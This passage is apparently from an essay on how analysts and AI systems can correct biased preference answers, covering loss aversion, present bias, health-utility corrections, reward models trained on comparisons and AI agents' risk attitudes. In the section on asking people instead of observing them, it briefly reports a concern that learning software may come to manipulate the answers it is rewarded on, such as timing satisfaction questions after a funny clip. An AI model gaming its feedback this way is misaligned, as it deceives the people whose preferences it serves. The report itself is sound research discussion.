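Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a rule that requires no theory of why people answer as they do. An analyst may rank A above B for a person only if that person never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is framed. For a driver with the median Danish values, a route that saves an hour for 5 kroner is better than the slow one, because she would choose it under either wording, and at 50 kroner it is worse. If the cost falls between her buying price of 8.7 kroner and her selling price of 38.4, the analyst can't rank the routes under this rule.

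This avoids imposing a preference on her, but it leaves the assistant without guidance for most of the routes it has to choose between. Adding frames can only increase the number of pairs that the rule leaves unranked. Random mistakes also leave pairs unranked. If someone prefers A but makes one mistake in ten, she will choose A in both of two frames 81 per cent of the time, but in all of ten frames only 35 per cent of the time. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to leave out choices based on a misunderstanding. That makes the rule more useful, but someone has to decide which choices to leave out.

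Goldin and Reck (2020) get more out of conflicting answers by studying a whole group. Suppose a phone company assigns the default at random, and 70 per cent of customers choose plan A when A is the default, compared with 40 per cent when B is. Assume that a default can attract people but never puts them off. The 40 per cent who choose A against the default would then choose it under either default. Likewise, the 30 per cent who choose B when A is the default would always choose B. The remaining 30 per cent take whichever plan is the default. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

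40 / (40 + 30) = 57 per cent.

The company can work this out without asking anyone twice. The assumption about defaults matters less than one might expect. If 5 per cent of customers always rejected the default, the figure would be 58 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the 57 per cent describes only people who choose consistently. Depending on what the other 30 per cent want, the share of all customers who prefer A could be between 40 and 70 per cent. Goldin and Reck show how to adjust the figure for observable differences between customers. Suppose half the customers are new. Of these, 90 per cent choose A when it is the default and 40 per cent when it isn't. For established customers, the shares are 50 and 40 per cent. Among consistent choosers, 80 per cent of new customers and 44 per cent of established ones then prefer A. New customers make up half of all customers but only 36 per cent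 of the consistent choosers, because more of them follow the default. Giving both groups equal weight raises the estimate from 57 to 62 per cent.

The adjustment works only if, within each group, the customers who follow the default want the same things as the rest, and the company can't check that from these data. Some customers may follow the default because they find the plans equally good, and if Slovic and Lichtenstein are right, others may have no preference to estimate.

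### Whose view a corrected preference reflects

In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman developed software that corrected users' commands, following a philosophy he called "Do What I Mean". As Lyngs and colleagues recount, critics said it did what Teitelman would have meant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a similar objection to economists who correct people's choices for bias. They argue that these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person and try to "purify" the person's choices until only that agent's preferences remain.

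Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to expect a person free of reasoning errors to have consistent preferences. They imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect information, attention and self-control, who may still want whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. His reasoning contains no error to correct, so an analyst who concludes that he really prefers fruit has added that preference herself.

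The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that a purified preference can be an account of what matters most to a person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute", and doesn't have to be hidden in the person's head. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to let people do this. Hausman's reply is a good one when people revise their own choices after a neutral prompt, but it doesn't help an analyst who corrects the answers of people she never contacts again.

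Another reply is that somebody has to decide what goes at the front of the counter. Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they want at the time. A cafeteria can provide that opportunity by stocking both cake and fruit, and a travel assistant can provide it by showing both routes. But if the driver has asked the assistant to choose for her, it still has to work out what she wants.

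Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that analysts' favoured corrections are often as questionable as the choices they correct. The economist Bryan Caplan, in his Econlib review of the book, quotes their example of a law that gives workers extra benefits by default. Suppose a week of extra holiday costs a worker 500 euros in wages. She would pay 400 euros to get it, but once she has it, she wouldn't give it up for less than 700. The law makes her better off if her true valuation is 700 euros, but worse off if it is 400. Her keeping the holiday doesn't show which valuation is right, because status-quo bias would also lead her to keep it.

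Caplan thinks that the main findings of behavioural economics survive the book's criticisms. He finds it sensible for parents to love the children they have, even though they would have loved different ones as much, but he finds it silly to become attached to a particular bag of peaches. Most people would probably agree, but Caplan admits that he can't state the difference formally. His example therefore also supports Rizzo and Whitman, because it relies on a judgement about what deserves attachment to tell a taste from an error.

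### Fruit a week ahead, crisps at the door

Economists who treat present bias as an error usually set β to 1 and leave the person's other preferences unchanged, which favours the answer she gave in advance. In the earlier example, fruit is then worth 25 + 200 = 225 and crisps are worth 100 + 100 = 200, so she should get the fruit, whatever she says at the door.

The case for favoring the earlier answer is that someone choosing a week ahead gives equal weight to every day her choice will affect. She would also give the same answer on almost any day except the day of delivery. Caplan adds that predictably changing one's mind is a strong sign of irrationality. Even if he is right, that doesn't show which of the two answers is irrational.

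The person at the door has advantages too, because she knows how hungry she is and what sort of day she has had, which she could only guess a week earlier. Planning a healthy snack was also easy when she would not have to eat it until later. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither snack above the other, since she chooses fruit a week ahead and crisps at the door.

Some economists favour the advance answer because they see the crisps as a harm that today's self does to later selves, much like pollution. In a comment on Caplan's review, Rizzo objects to treating a person's successive selves as separate people. He thinks of a single self that changes gradually and learns from experience. On this view, changing her mind at the door could be part of how she finds out what she likes.

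Rizzo and Whitman also question whether consistency is worth having for its own sake. They cite a study of 881 people in which those who chose inconsistently over time earned substantially more from the experiment than those who chose consistently, because the consistent people were more often impatient. They also suggest that hyperbolic discounting may come from how people perceive time. A year is four times as long as three months, but people in one experiment judged it to be only 35 per cent longer. Caplan accepts the finding but sees misjudging time as a second error that doesn't excuse hyperbolic discounting.

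Asking why someone changed her answer may help more than asking when she gave it. If she takes the crisps because she has missed lunch, she has learned something she didn't know a week earlier, and the service should follow the later answer. If she says that this happens every week and she wishes it didn't, there is a stronger case for following the advance answer. The service could show her both answers on another day, when no food is within reach and she remembers how each snack turned out, though her reply will also depend somewhat on the moment. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether a system should use the latest answer or an average over a day, a week or a year, and these arguments don't establish which period is right.

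### Whether a loss should count for more

If losing an hour will upset a driver twice as much as gaining one would please her, an assistant that resets her λ to 1, weighting losses and gains equally, will choose routes that make her less happy. For this reason, Rizzo and Whitman call loss aversion a taste, like a worker's preference for pleasant working conditions.

Benjamin and colleagues found some evidence that comparisons with a reference point can survive reflection. One principle they tested was that a safe investment someone has already turned down shouldn't affect her later choices. Students violated it in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end, although violations of the other principles fell sharply. Some students seem to have still cared, even after reflection, about what they could have had. But the rejected investment made about as many students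 more cautious as less cautious, which a simple theory of loss aversion doesn't predict.

People may also be wrong about how a loss will feel. Kermer and colleagues (2006) found that people expected losing a small gamble to affect them more than winning it, but those who lost were less upset than they had predicted. If a high λ comes from such a mistaken forecast, correcting the forecast brings the decision closer to what the person is trying to achieve. However, losing a few dollars in a laboratory is weak evidence of how people would feel about losing a home.

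How long the feeling lasts matters as well. Suppose an hour is worth 20 kroner to a driver, or 40 while she still experiences it as a loss. A new timetable makes each of her 200 trips a year ten minutes longer, and she gets used to it after 10 trips. Over the year, the lost time costs her an average of

(10·40 + 190·20)/200 = 21 kroner an hour.

The right figure would be 40 for a single delay that she never gets used to. Her answer to a question about losing an hour doesn't show which case applies.

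Mug experiments don't show how long such feelings last either, because they usually measure attachment within minutes of handing over the mug. Rizzo and Whitman point out that the attachment might fade or grow stronger over the following weeks. A company that plans to remove a feature can test this by removing it for a small group first, asking them beforehand how much they expect to mind and a month afterward how much they do.

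## Correcting answers with a formula

A health ministry that surveyed thousands of people last year has only their answers and can no longer ask them to resolve conflicts. For cases like this, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a formula in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. They use prospect theory to describe how a person arrived at an answer and to work back to the utility behind it, then put that utility into expected utility theory to recommend a decision. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, re-examines the proposal and notes that Bleichrodt and his colleagues prefer an interactive session, in which an interviewer asks the person to reconsider inconsistent choices. They call their formula a "quick and dirty" substitute for such a session.

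The proposal comes from health economics, where analysts rate life with an illness on a utility scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Many measure this utility with a probability equivalent, which they call a standard gamble. Suppose a man with chronic back pain could have an operation that would either cure or kill him, and would accept it only if the chance of a cure were at least 80 per cent. Under expected utility, life with back pain has a utility of 0.80 for him. A treatment that relieved the pain for ten years would be worth 10·(1 − 0.80), or 2 years of full health. If his real utility were 0.51, the same treatment would be worth 4.9 years, and a ministry would have reason to pay more than twice as much for it.

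### From the answer back to the utility

The correction assumes that the man takes the sure outcome, life with back pain, as his reference point. If its utility is U, a cure is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. At the chance p where he finds the operation and the back pain equally good, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)·(1 − U) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·U.

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).

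The functions w⁺ and w⁻ give the weight that a person attaches to the probability of a gain and of a loss. If he weights probabilities at face value and λ is 1, the formula returns p. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of both functions is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It turns an 80 per cent chance of a cure into a weight of 0.61 and a 20 per cent chance of death into a weight of 0.26.

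With λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, the man's utility falls from 0.80 to 0.8/(0.8 + 2.25·0.2), or 0.64. Adding the 1992 probability weights lowers it to about 0.51. On these figures, most of his reluctance to have the operation comes from loss aversion and his distorted view of the odds, and his back pain is much worse than his answer suggested.

A certainty equivalent for an 80 per cent chance of the best result needs a different correction. If the person takes death as her reference point, every outcome is a gain, λ drops out, and the utility of the outcome she names is w⁺(0.80), or 0.61. The formula therefore lowers probability equivalents more than certainty equivalents, which is the right direction because uncorrected probability equivalents usually imply higher utilities than certainty equivalents do.

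### The first test

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested the formula on 48 people's answers to questions about gambles on years of life. Half gave their certainty equivalents first, and the other half started with their probability equivalents. Everyone also answered questions using the trade-off method, in which probability weights cancel out.

The median participant found 12 years for certain as good as an even chance of 40 years or none, which under expected utility gives 12 years a utility of 0.50. But the median participant also required a 60 per cent chance of the 40 years to give up 10 certain years, which gives 10 years a utility of 0.60. Together, these answers imply that 10 years of life are better than 12. Correcting them with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values gives utilities of 0.42 for 12 years and 0.35 for 10 years, so the longer life has the higher utility. Bleichrodt,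 Pinto and Wakker report that their correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods over the whole experiment.

λ and the weights came from an older experiment about money, so nobody had adjusted them to make these answers agree. This counts in the formula's favour, but the reference point was less firmly settled in advance. In a certainty equivalent, people might count from death or from the full 40 years, and the evidence that they counted from death came from the answers themselves. An analyst who can choose the reference point after seeing the data is more likely to make two methods agree.

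### Later tests

Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, looked for agreement within a single method. He asked 30 people, most of them students, about years of life in full health. In gambles between 40 years and immediate death, the median utilities were 0.75 for 10 years and 0.90 for 20. Oliver then made 10 years the bad outcome instead of death. Someone with the median utilities should now find 20 certain years as good as a chance r of 40 years where

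0.90 = r·1 + (1 − r)·0.75,

so r should be 0.60. When Oliver changed the bad outcome in this way, people tended to ask for a higher chance, which made the 20 years look more valuable than before.

Under expected utility, three of Oliver's seven comparisons showed a significant inconsistency. Correcting for loss aversion alone, with λ = 2.25, reduced the number to one. Adding the 1992 probability weights brought it back to three, and using the weights without loss aversion produced five. Oliver suggests that weights estimated from gambles on money may not suit decisions about length of life. With only 30 people, a difference can stop being significant without having disappeared, so the case for correcting for loss aversion alone is tentative.

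Two of the original authors and two colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005). They brought 65 economics students in Murcia to five sessions at least a week apart and used a different method in each. Two health states and three durations gave 60 comparisons between pairs of methods. Under expected utility, 44 of them showed significant differences. Prospect theory reduced this to 33 with the 1992 values and to 15 with values fitted to the students' answers. The last figure makes the theory look better than it should, because the researchers chose the values that made the methods agree best. It doesn't show how well those values would work for other people.

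In some comparisons, correcting with the 1992 values widened the gap between methods. Two of the five methods have no sure outcome. In one of them, respondents state what chance of full health would be as good as a 35 per cent chance of living in the poorer state, with death as the alternative in both cases. For one state lasting 24 years, the median answer was 17 per cent, which under expected utility gives the state a utility of 0.17/0.35, or 0.49. The median probability equivalent for the same state was 0.68. Correcting both medians lowers the 0.68 to 0.40 and raises the 0.49 to 0.70, so the gap grows from 0.19 to 0.30 and reverses direction.

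The students' answers were consistent under plain expected utility when both options were risky, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest such questions as a possible alternative to correcting answers. If an analyst can still choose the questions, this seems better because it needs no assumption about λ. But people then have to compare two gambles, which many find harder than comparing a gamble with a certain outcome.

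### One λ for everybody

The corrections that used the 1992 values applied one λ to everybody, although about half of the American public appears to be loss tolerant. For a person who gives a probability equivalent of 0.80, the correct utility depends heavily on λ:

| Person's λ | Correcting for λ only | Correcting for λ and the 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
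| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2.25 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

If the man with back pain has a λ of 0.8, the loss-aversion step should raise his utility from 0.80 to 0.83, but the average correction lowers it to 0.64. If he also weights probabilities as the 1992 formula assumes, his utility is 0.75, which is much closer to his uncorrected answer of 0.80 than to the 0.51 that the full average correction gives.

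Using one λ for everyone causes less error when a ministry needs only the average utility of a population. Suppose half the people who answer 0.80 have a λ of 0.8 and the other half have a λ of 3.7, for a mean of 2.25. Correcting each person's answer with their own λ gives an average utility of 0.68, and using 2.25 for everyone gives 0.64. That error is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that 2.25 is the right average for the population. If the typical person in the survey has a λ near 1, the correction introduces a bias of 0.16 into an answer that had none.

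The alternative is to measure λ for each person. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, did so with 97 students in Rotterdam, using gambles on years of life. The median λ was 2, and 13 per cent of the students were loss tolerant. They also measured how each student weighted probabilities and how the value of extra years declined, then corrected standard gambles and time trade-offs for three health states. In a time trade-off, a person who finds 13 years in full health as good as 20 years with an illness gives the illness a utility of 13/20, or 0.65.

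Before the correction, the standard gamble gave utilities 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the time trade-off. Afterwards the differences were 0.01 to 0.04 and no longer significant. The differences shrank this much only when Lipman and colleagues joined each student's measured points with straight lines. When they fitted the usual curves to the same answers, differences of 0.09 to 0.11 remained. The only obvious reason for an analyst to prefer straight lines is that they make the methods agree.

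Individual estimates also contain errors. In the same study, 29 of the 97 students gave a health state a lower value than another that was worse in at least one respect and better in none. Leaving these students out didn't change the main results, but their inconsistency shows how rough a single person's answers can be. If the woman whose λ is 1 sometimes answers at random, and her λ is estimated at 1.45 as a result, correcting her 0.80 for loss aversion will wrongly lower it to 0.73.

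Whether it is better to correct a person's answers with his own λ or with the population average depends on how large these errors are compared with the real differences between people. The answers of the man from the adaptive questionnaire gave a λ of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, while the population averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error is therefore 1 using his answers alone and 0.5 using the population average. Combining the two gives a λ of 1.8 with a typical error of 0.45, and corrects a probability equivalent of 0.80 to 0.69. When answers are noisy, the average can be more accurate than the person's own estimate, and a combination is more accurate than either.

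More questions would reduce the error for each individual. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, put the minimum at about 10 to 12 certainty equivalents per person, which takes about a quarter of an hour. In that time, an interviewer could instead show the person her conflicting answers and let her decide, the step the formula was meant to replace.

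### Correcting prices

Buying and selling prices allow a correction that doesn't require λ at all. In the simple model of the mug experiment, an owner asks λ times what the mug is worth to her, and a buyer offers that worth divided by λ. If λ is the same for mugs and for money, multiplying the two prices makes it cancel:

value = √(selling price × buying price).

For the median Danish driver this gives √(38.4·8.7), or about 18 kroner an hour.

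The choosers in the mug experiments can be used to check the formula, because they neither owned a mug nor had to pay for one. In one experiment the median seller asked $7.12 and the median buyer offered $2.87, so the formula gives $4.52, nearly half as much again as the median chooser's value of $3.12. In the repeat with price tags, the formula gives $3.74, close to the choosers' $3.50. The formula assumes that buyers are reluctant to part with money, which was true only in the repeat. An analyst has no easy way of knowing whether buyers are reluctant without recruiting choosers, whose answers would make the formula unnecessary.

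### Correcting for delay

A similar correction exists for present bias. Suppose a customer says a benefit she will receive next month is worth 88 euros to her now. If β is 0.8 and δ is 1, she has discounted the benefit by a fifth only because it isn't immediate, and its corrected value is 88/0.8, or 110 euros. If δ were below 1, the analyst would still divide only by β, treating steady impatience as part of her preferences.

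Dividing by β assumes that a person's interest is what she would want if she gave the present no extra weight. She takes this view when she orders fruit a week ahead. If the person at the door is the better judge of what she wants, 88 euros is the right figure. The correction for loss aversion rests on a similar assumption. Sugden points out that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker intend it only for cases where the wording of the question determines what counts as a loss. When a company takes away a feature that people use, the loss is real, and setting λ to 1 would leave out something that may matter to them.

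An average β can be as misleading as an average λ. Dividing by the Rotterdam students' β of 0.92 for money would turn 88 euros into about 96, but an answer from someone who discounts at a constant rate needs no correction. Distrust causes errors too. The woman who sees a 10 per cent chance that a promised 100 euros won't arrive will say the promise is worth 90 euros now. Dividing her answer by 0.9 gives 100, which ignores a risk she may have judged correctly. Choices between two future dates need no correction, because β cancels.

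### Agreement and what people want

The experiments show that a formula can sometimes make two methods give the same value, but that value doesn't necessarily reflect what the person wants. Any formula that shrinks all utilities towards zero will bring them closer together. The individual corrections in Rotterdam did more than that, because they shrank the gaps by a larger proportion than the utilities, but they also lowered the utilities a lot. For the mildest of the three health states, the students' time trade-offs gave 0.665 before correction and 0.492 after, compared with the official Dutch value of 0.876. Lipman and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the uncorrected and official values to their young and healthy sample, and they think the low corrected values need further research.

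Two methods may also share a bias that the formula does not remove. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time tradeoff utilities* tested several corrections on 45 healthy people and six states of rheumatoid arthritis, and argues that time trade-offs, like standard gambles, overstate utility. If so, lowering standard gamble utilities to match uncorrected time trade-off utilities would still leave them too high.

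Comparing the corrected utilities with direct judgements is a more informative test than comparing them with another gamble, because direct judgements involve no odds to distort. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, derived the utility of money from risky choices and also asked people to judge directly how strongly they preferred one amount to another. They argue that prospect theory can reconcile the two. Direct judgements are still stated preferences, though, and a person could misjudge both the gambles and the strength of their preferences.

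Sugden doubts that there is a true preference for the formula to recover, just as he doubts that the cafeteria customer has one. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which consistent set is hers.

He reads the 2001 proposal more modestly, as what he calls regularisation. A ministry that divides a budget between patients needs a consistent measure, and wants it to follow citizens' preferences as far as possible. It can set λ to 1 because it has decided that public spending shouldn't depend on the wording of a survey question, without implying that anyone answered wrongly. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker come close to this position when they describe the biases as faults of the measuring instrument rather than irrationality in the person.

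That justification is sound for a ministry, which is accountable for its rules anyway, but weaker for a travel assistant that acts for a single driver. She asked it to find the route she wants, and she could reasonably object if it replaced her answer with one based on a theory of public decisions.

Before correcting a whole survey, an analyst can test the formula on a few dozen respondents who are willing to discuss their answers. She computes their corrected utilities, then shows them where their answers conflict and lets them revise. The revised answers may also be wrong, but they are what the formula is meant to approximate. If most people who first said 0.80 settle near the corrected value of 0.64, she has some grounds for correcting the rest of the survey. If they stay near 0.80, she should leave the other answers as they are.

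## Learning systems that allow for biased answers

The developers of a language model may collect thousands of comparisons from people they never hear from again. They can't show these people where their answers conflict, and they seldom know anyone's λ or β. Any correction for bias therefore has to be part of the software that learns from the answers.

### From comparisons to scores

Such software usually learns a score for each option with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who described it in 1952. If A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

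1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

DEEP, the adaptive questionnaire, uses the same curve. The software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With only two options, A and B, the gap between their scores is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who picked A. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 60 per cent share gives 0.41. The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 60 per cent prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the model predicts that 78 per cent will prefer A to C.

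Now suppose A and B are equally good, but the way the question presents A leads 60 per cent of people to pick it. After 100 answers, the learned gap is 0.41 with a margin of error of 0.40. After 10,000 answers, the gap is still 0.41 but the margin is 0.04, so the software assigns near certainty to a difference that doesn't exist. The error also affects predictions about other options. The software still predicts that 78 per cent will prefer A to C, when the right figure is 70.

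When a language model is trained on people's comparisons of its replies, a neural network learns from those comparisons to score a reply from its text. If raters favour replies that describe a plan as avoiding a loss over equally good replies that describe it as a gain, the network may learn to give higher scores to replies that mention losses. Training the language model towards high scores would then make it mention losses more often.

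Developers can reduce the problem by recording the frame and giving it its own term:

log-odds of picking A = (r_A − r_B) + b·x,

where x is 1 when the frame favours A and −1 when it favours B. Suppose 80 per cent pick A when the frame favours it and 60 per cent when the frame favours B. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the gap between the scores is 0.90, which corresponds to a share of 71 per cent, and b is 0.49. As with defaults, the average of the two frames may differ from what people would choose without one.

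This method requires each option to sometimes appear in the favourable frame. If A is the current version of a product and the form always marks it as current, x is always 1 and the answers show only the sum of the gap and b. A sum of 0.41 could mean that A is better and people are unbiased, that the two are equally good and people are biased, or that A is worse and people are very biased.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

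Researchers met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what people want from what they do. Most methods assumed that people choose the best option apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also allows for hyperbolic discounting. In its example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but eats at a doughnut shop on the way. A model that allows only for random slips can't easily explain why she took that route. The paper's model gives each restaurant an immediate and a delayed value, and allows for the possibility that Alice didn't foresee the temptation. It then infers that she prefers the café, but not by much, since with a strong preference she would have walked past the shop.

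In another of their examples, a person eats doughnuts on two trips. On a third, the person takes a detour to avoid the doughnut shop on the shortest route and eats at the café. The software gave a 59 per cent probability that this person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought so too. Evans and colleagues count this as support for their model, but with only 50 people, 54 per cent is within the margin of error of an even split. The trips were also invented, so the test can't show whether either the software or the 50 people were right about what a real person wants.

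Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. They divide a person into a set of wants and a planner, the rule that turns wants into actions. A customer who takes crisps may like crisps best and choose well. She may prefer fruit and give in to temptation, or she may hate crisps and always choose what she likes least. For any set of wants an observer proposes, there is a planner that would produce everything she does. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because there would also be a planner that fits her behaviour in those.

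Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the customer wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does. Both require little more than a description of her behaviour, while a realistic explanation must also specify each of her biases and its size. They prove that the absurd explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language. They argue well that the realistic explanation is longer, but do not prove it.

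Asking the customer doesn't avoid the result, because answering a question is also behaviour. If she says that she prefers fruit, her answer also fits a planner that always states the opposite of what she wants. Nobody takes this explanation seriously, since people assume that others mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that observation can't supply it. Randomising the wording of a question also relies on a normative assumption. The experiment measures how much the wording changes people's answers, but the designer has to assume that the change isn't part of what they want.

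### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn from examples how simulated people plan, then used it to infer what they wanted. The simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares were worth seeking or avoiding, and some had biases such as hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence. The researchers measured success as the share of the possible reward that someone acting on the inferred wants could collect.

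Across twelve kinds of simulated people, software that assumed perfect planning achieved 67 per cent of the possible reward, and software that assumed random slips achieved 80 per cent. Software that learned how the people planned achieved 85 to 90 per cent, depending on the method. But each successful method relied on an extra assumption. In one, the researchers gave the network the simulated people's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the others, the network started as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted. When Shah and colleagues removed that starting point, the software achieved 3 per cent or less, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect.

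Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the simulated people planned perfectly, exact planning achieved 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support that conclusion for simulated people who never make random slips, but not for most of those who do. For hyperbolic discounters who also made slips, an exact planner that assumed perfect choices achieved 48 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent for the best learned planner. Real people make slips, so the second comparison is closer to a real questionnaire, although an exact planner that allowed for slips would have been a fairer comparison.

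Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much assuming the wrong bias harms inferences about what people want. They also used simulations, because researchers can't assign biases to real people or check inferred wants against the true ones. In one set of experiments, each simulated person had one of 64 possible sets of wants. The software's penalty was −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the true set. Giving all 64 sets equal probability results in a penalty of ln(64), or 4.2. If the software misreads the person's behaviour and gives the true set a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is 6.9, which is worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and guessed evenly.

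Chan and colleagues report that software can do worse by learning from a biased person than by guessing, if it treats that person as someone who only makes random mistakes. This also happened in the example with A and B, where a developer who guessed that they were equally good would have been right. Software that assumed the right type of bias and roughly the right strength did better than software that assumed random mistakes. That is encouraging for hyperbolic discounting, but harder to apply to loss aversion, because about half of American adults seem to weigh gains more heavily than losses.

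A bias can make behaviour more informative about preferences if the software accounts for it. A far-sighted driver may merge in the same way whether or not she likes to drive fast, so her merging reveals nothing about her taste for speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with random artificial worlds, every type of bias except the one that represented loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

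Some later work uses records of real behaviour. In *Probe*, Li and Zhao (2023) model customers who want one computer game and are offered a bundle that includes it. A customer may wrongly expect her future tastes to match her present ones, which affects how useful she thinks the other games will be. She also judges the price against the price she expected. Li and Zhao estimate these biases from each customer's past purchases, and report that their model balances missed purchases against wrongly predicted ones better than earlier models.

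Predicting a purchase doesn't show whether the customer was glad they made it. Li and Zhao also analyse how the first bias should affect bundle prices, so a seller could use the same estimates to profit from the bias.

### When clicks replace answers

Many recommendation systems learn from clicks, which record what people want at the moment of clicking. Suppose a documentary is worth 2 to a viewer while she watches it and 6 afterwards, and a series of short clips is worth 6 while she watches and 1 afterwards. With β = 0.5, the documentary is worth 5 to her when she opens the app and the clips are worth 6.5. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve, she picks the clips 82 per cent of the time. The service infers that the clips are better by 1.5, but the documentary is better by 1 when present and later value count equally.

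*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. The platform in the model is run solely for its users' benefit, but it observes only their engagement. Users can then spend a long time on the platform and get little out of it, and changes that steadily increase engagement can suddenly make them quit. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on the kind of content that produces it. The model is theoretical, so it shows how the problem can arise but doesn't measure how common it is.

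An explicit question can reveal the conflict. If the service asks the viewer in the morning what she would like to watch that evening, β applies to everything, so the documentary is worth 4 and the clips 3.5. She picks the documentary about 62 per cent of the time. The service can now detect that her plans differ from her clicks, but it can't work out β from these two answers because there are three unknowns: β, the difference in value while she watches and the difference afterwards. Asking her the next day how glad she was to have watched each would help estimate the difference afterwards, if she uses the scale consistently.

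*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives further reasons to ask people what they prefer instead of only observing their behaviour. People often don't act as they would want a machine to act for them, and software can choose questions that separate a preference from irrelevant noise. But the survey also describes a concern that software trained on people's answers may learn to influence those answers or exploit people's errors of judgement. For example, a service that is rewarded when viewers say they are satisfied may learn to ask them just after a funny clip.

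### Training people and interviewing them

Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. One study showed people the quantities that the learning model assumed they were comparing, another trained people to choose by the model's rule, and a third changed the wording of the question. All three methods had significant effects on how closely people's choices followed the assumed model.

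The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Researchers can check this most easily in a task where they already know what counts as a good result. No such standard exists when a person rates replies for comfort or tact, so training could replace her judgement with the developer's and still make her answers fit the model better. Changing the wording seems the least risky of the three methods because it doesn't tell her how to choose.

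A language model can also interview the user in ordinary language. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had language models ask people open questions or invent borderline cases for them to judge, on topics including which articles to recommend and when an act is morally acceptable. They mainly measured how well a model could predict the person's later judgements from the interview. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and people reported that the interviews took less effort.

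Like the test of DEEP, this measure can miss a bias that affects both sets of answers. If a model interviews a loss-averse driver about selling her time and then predicts her answers to more questions about selling, it may score well and still mislead an assistant that has to decide what she should pay. Developers can make the test harder by asking the later questions in the opposite frame, about buying time.

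### Attitudes to risk for an AI agent

An AI agent that acts for someone also needs to know which risks she would take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre restaurant.

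Prospect theory can describe the difference. Suppose the good dinner is worth 2.2, the mediocre one 1 and no dinner 0, and both people use the mediocre dinner as their reference point. The risk is worth taking if ½·1.2 is more than ½·λ·1, so Nate's λ is below 1.2 and Kate's is above it. An agent that knew only how much they liked each restaurant would make the same booking for both.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two designs for such an agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool uses an attitude that the developers have set or limited. A proxy depends on good elicitation, and they argue that some elicitation methods are much more reliable than others and that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. An off-the-shelf tool doesn't require elicitation, but a cautious setting for everybody would suit loss-tolerant users poorly.

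Developers of a proxy also have to establish whether the user's answer applies to one decision or to many. Someone with λ = 2 refuses an even chance of winning 15 euros or losing 10. If her agent refuses a hundred such gambles in a year, she forgoes 250 euros on average, although accepting them all would carry less than a 2 per cent chance of an overall loss. She might well want the agent to accept the whole series, so developers should ask about a year of small decisions as well as about a single one.

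### Biases of the language models themselves

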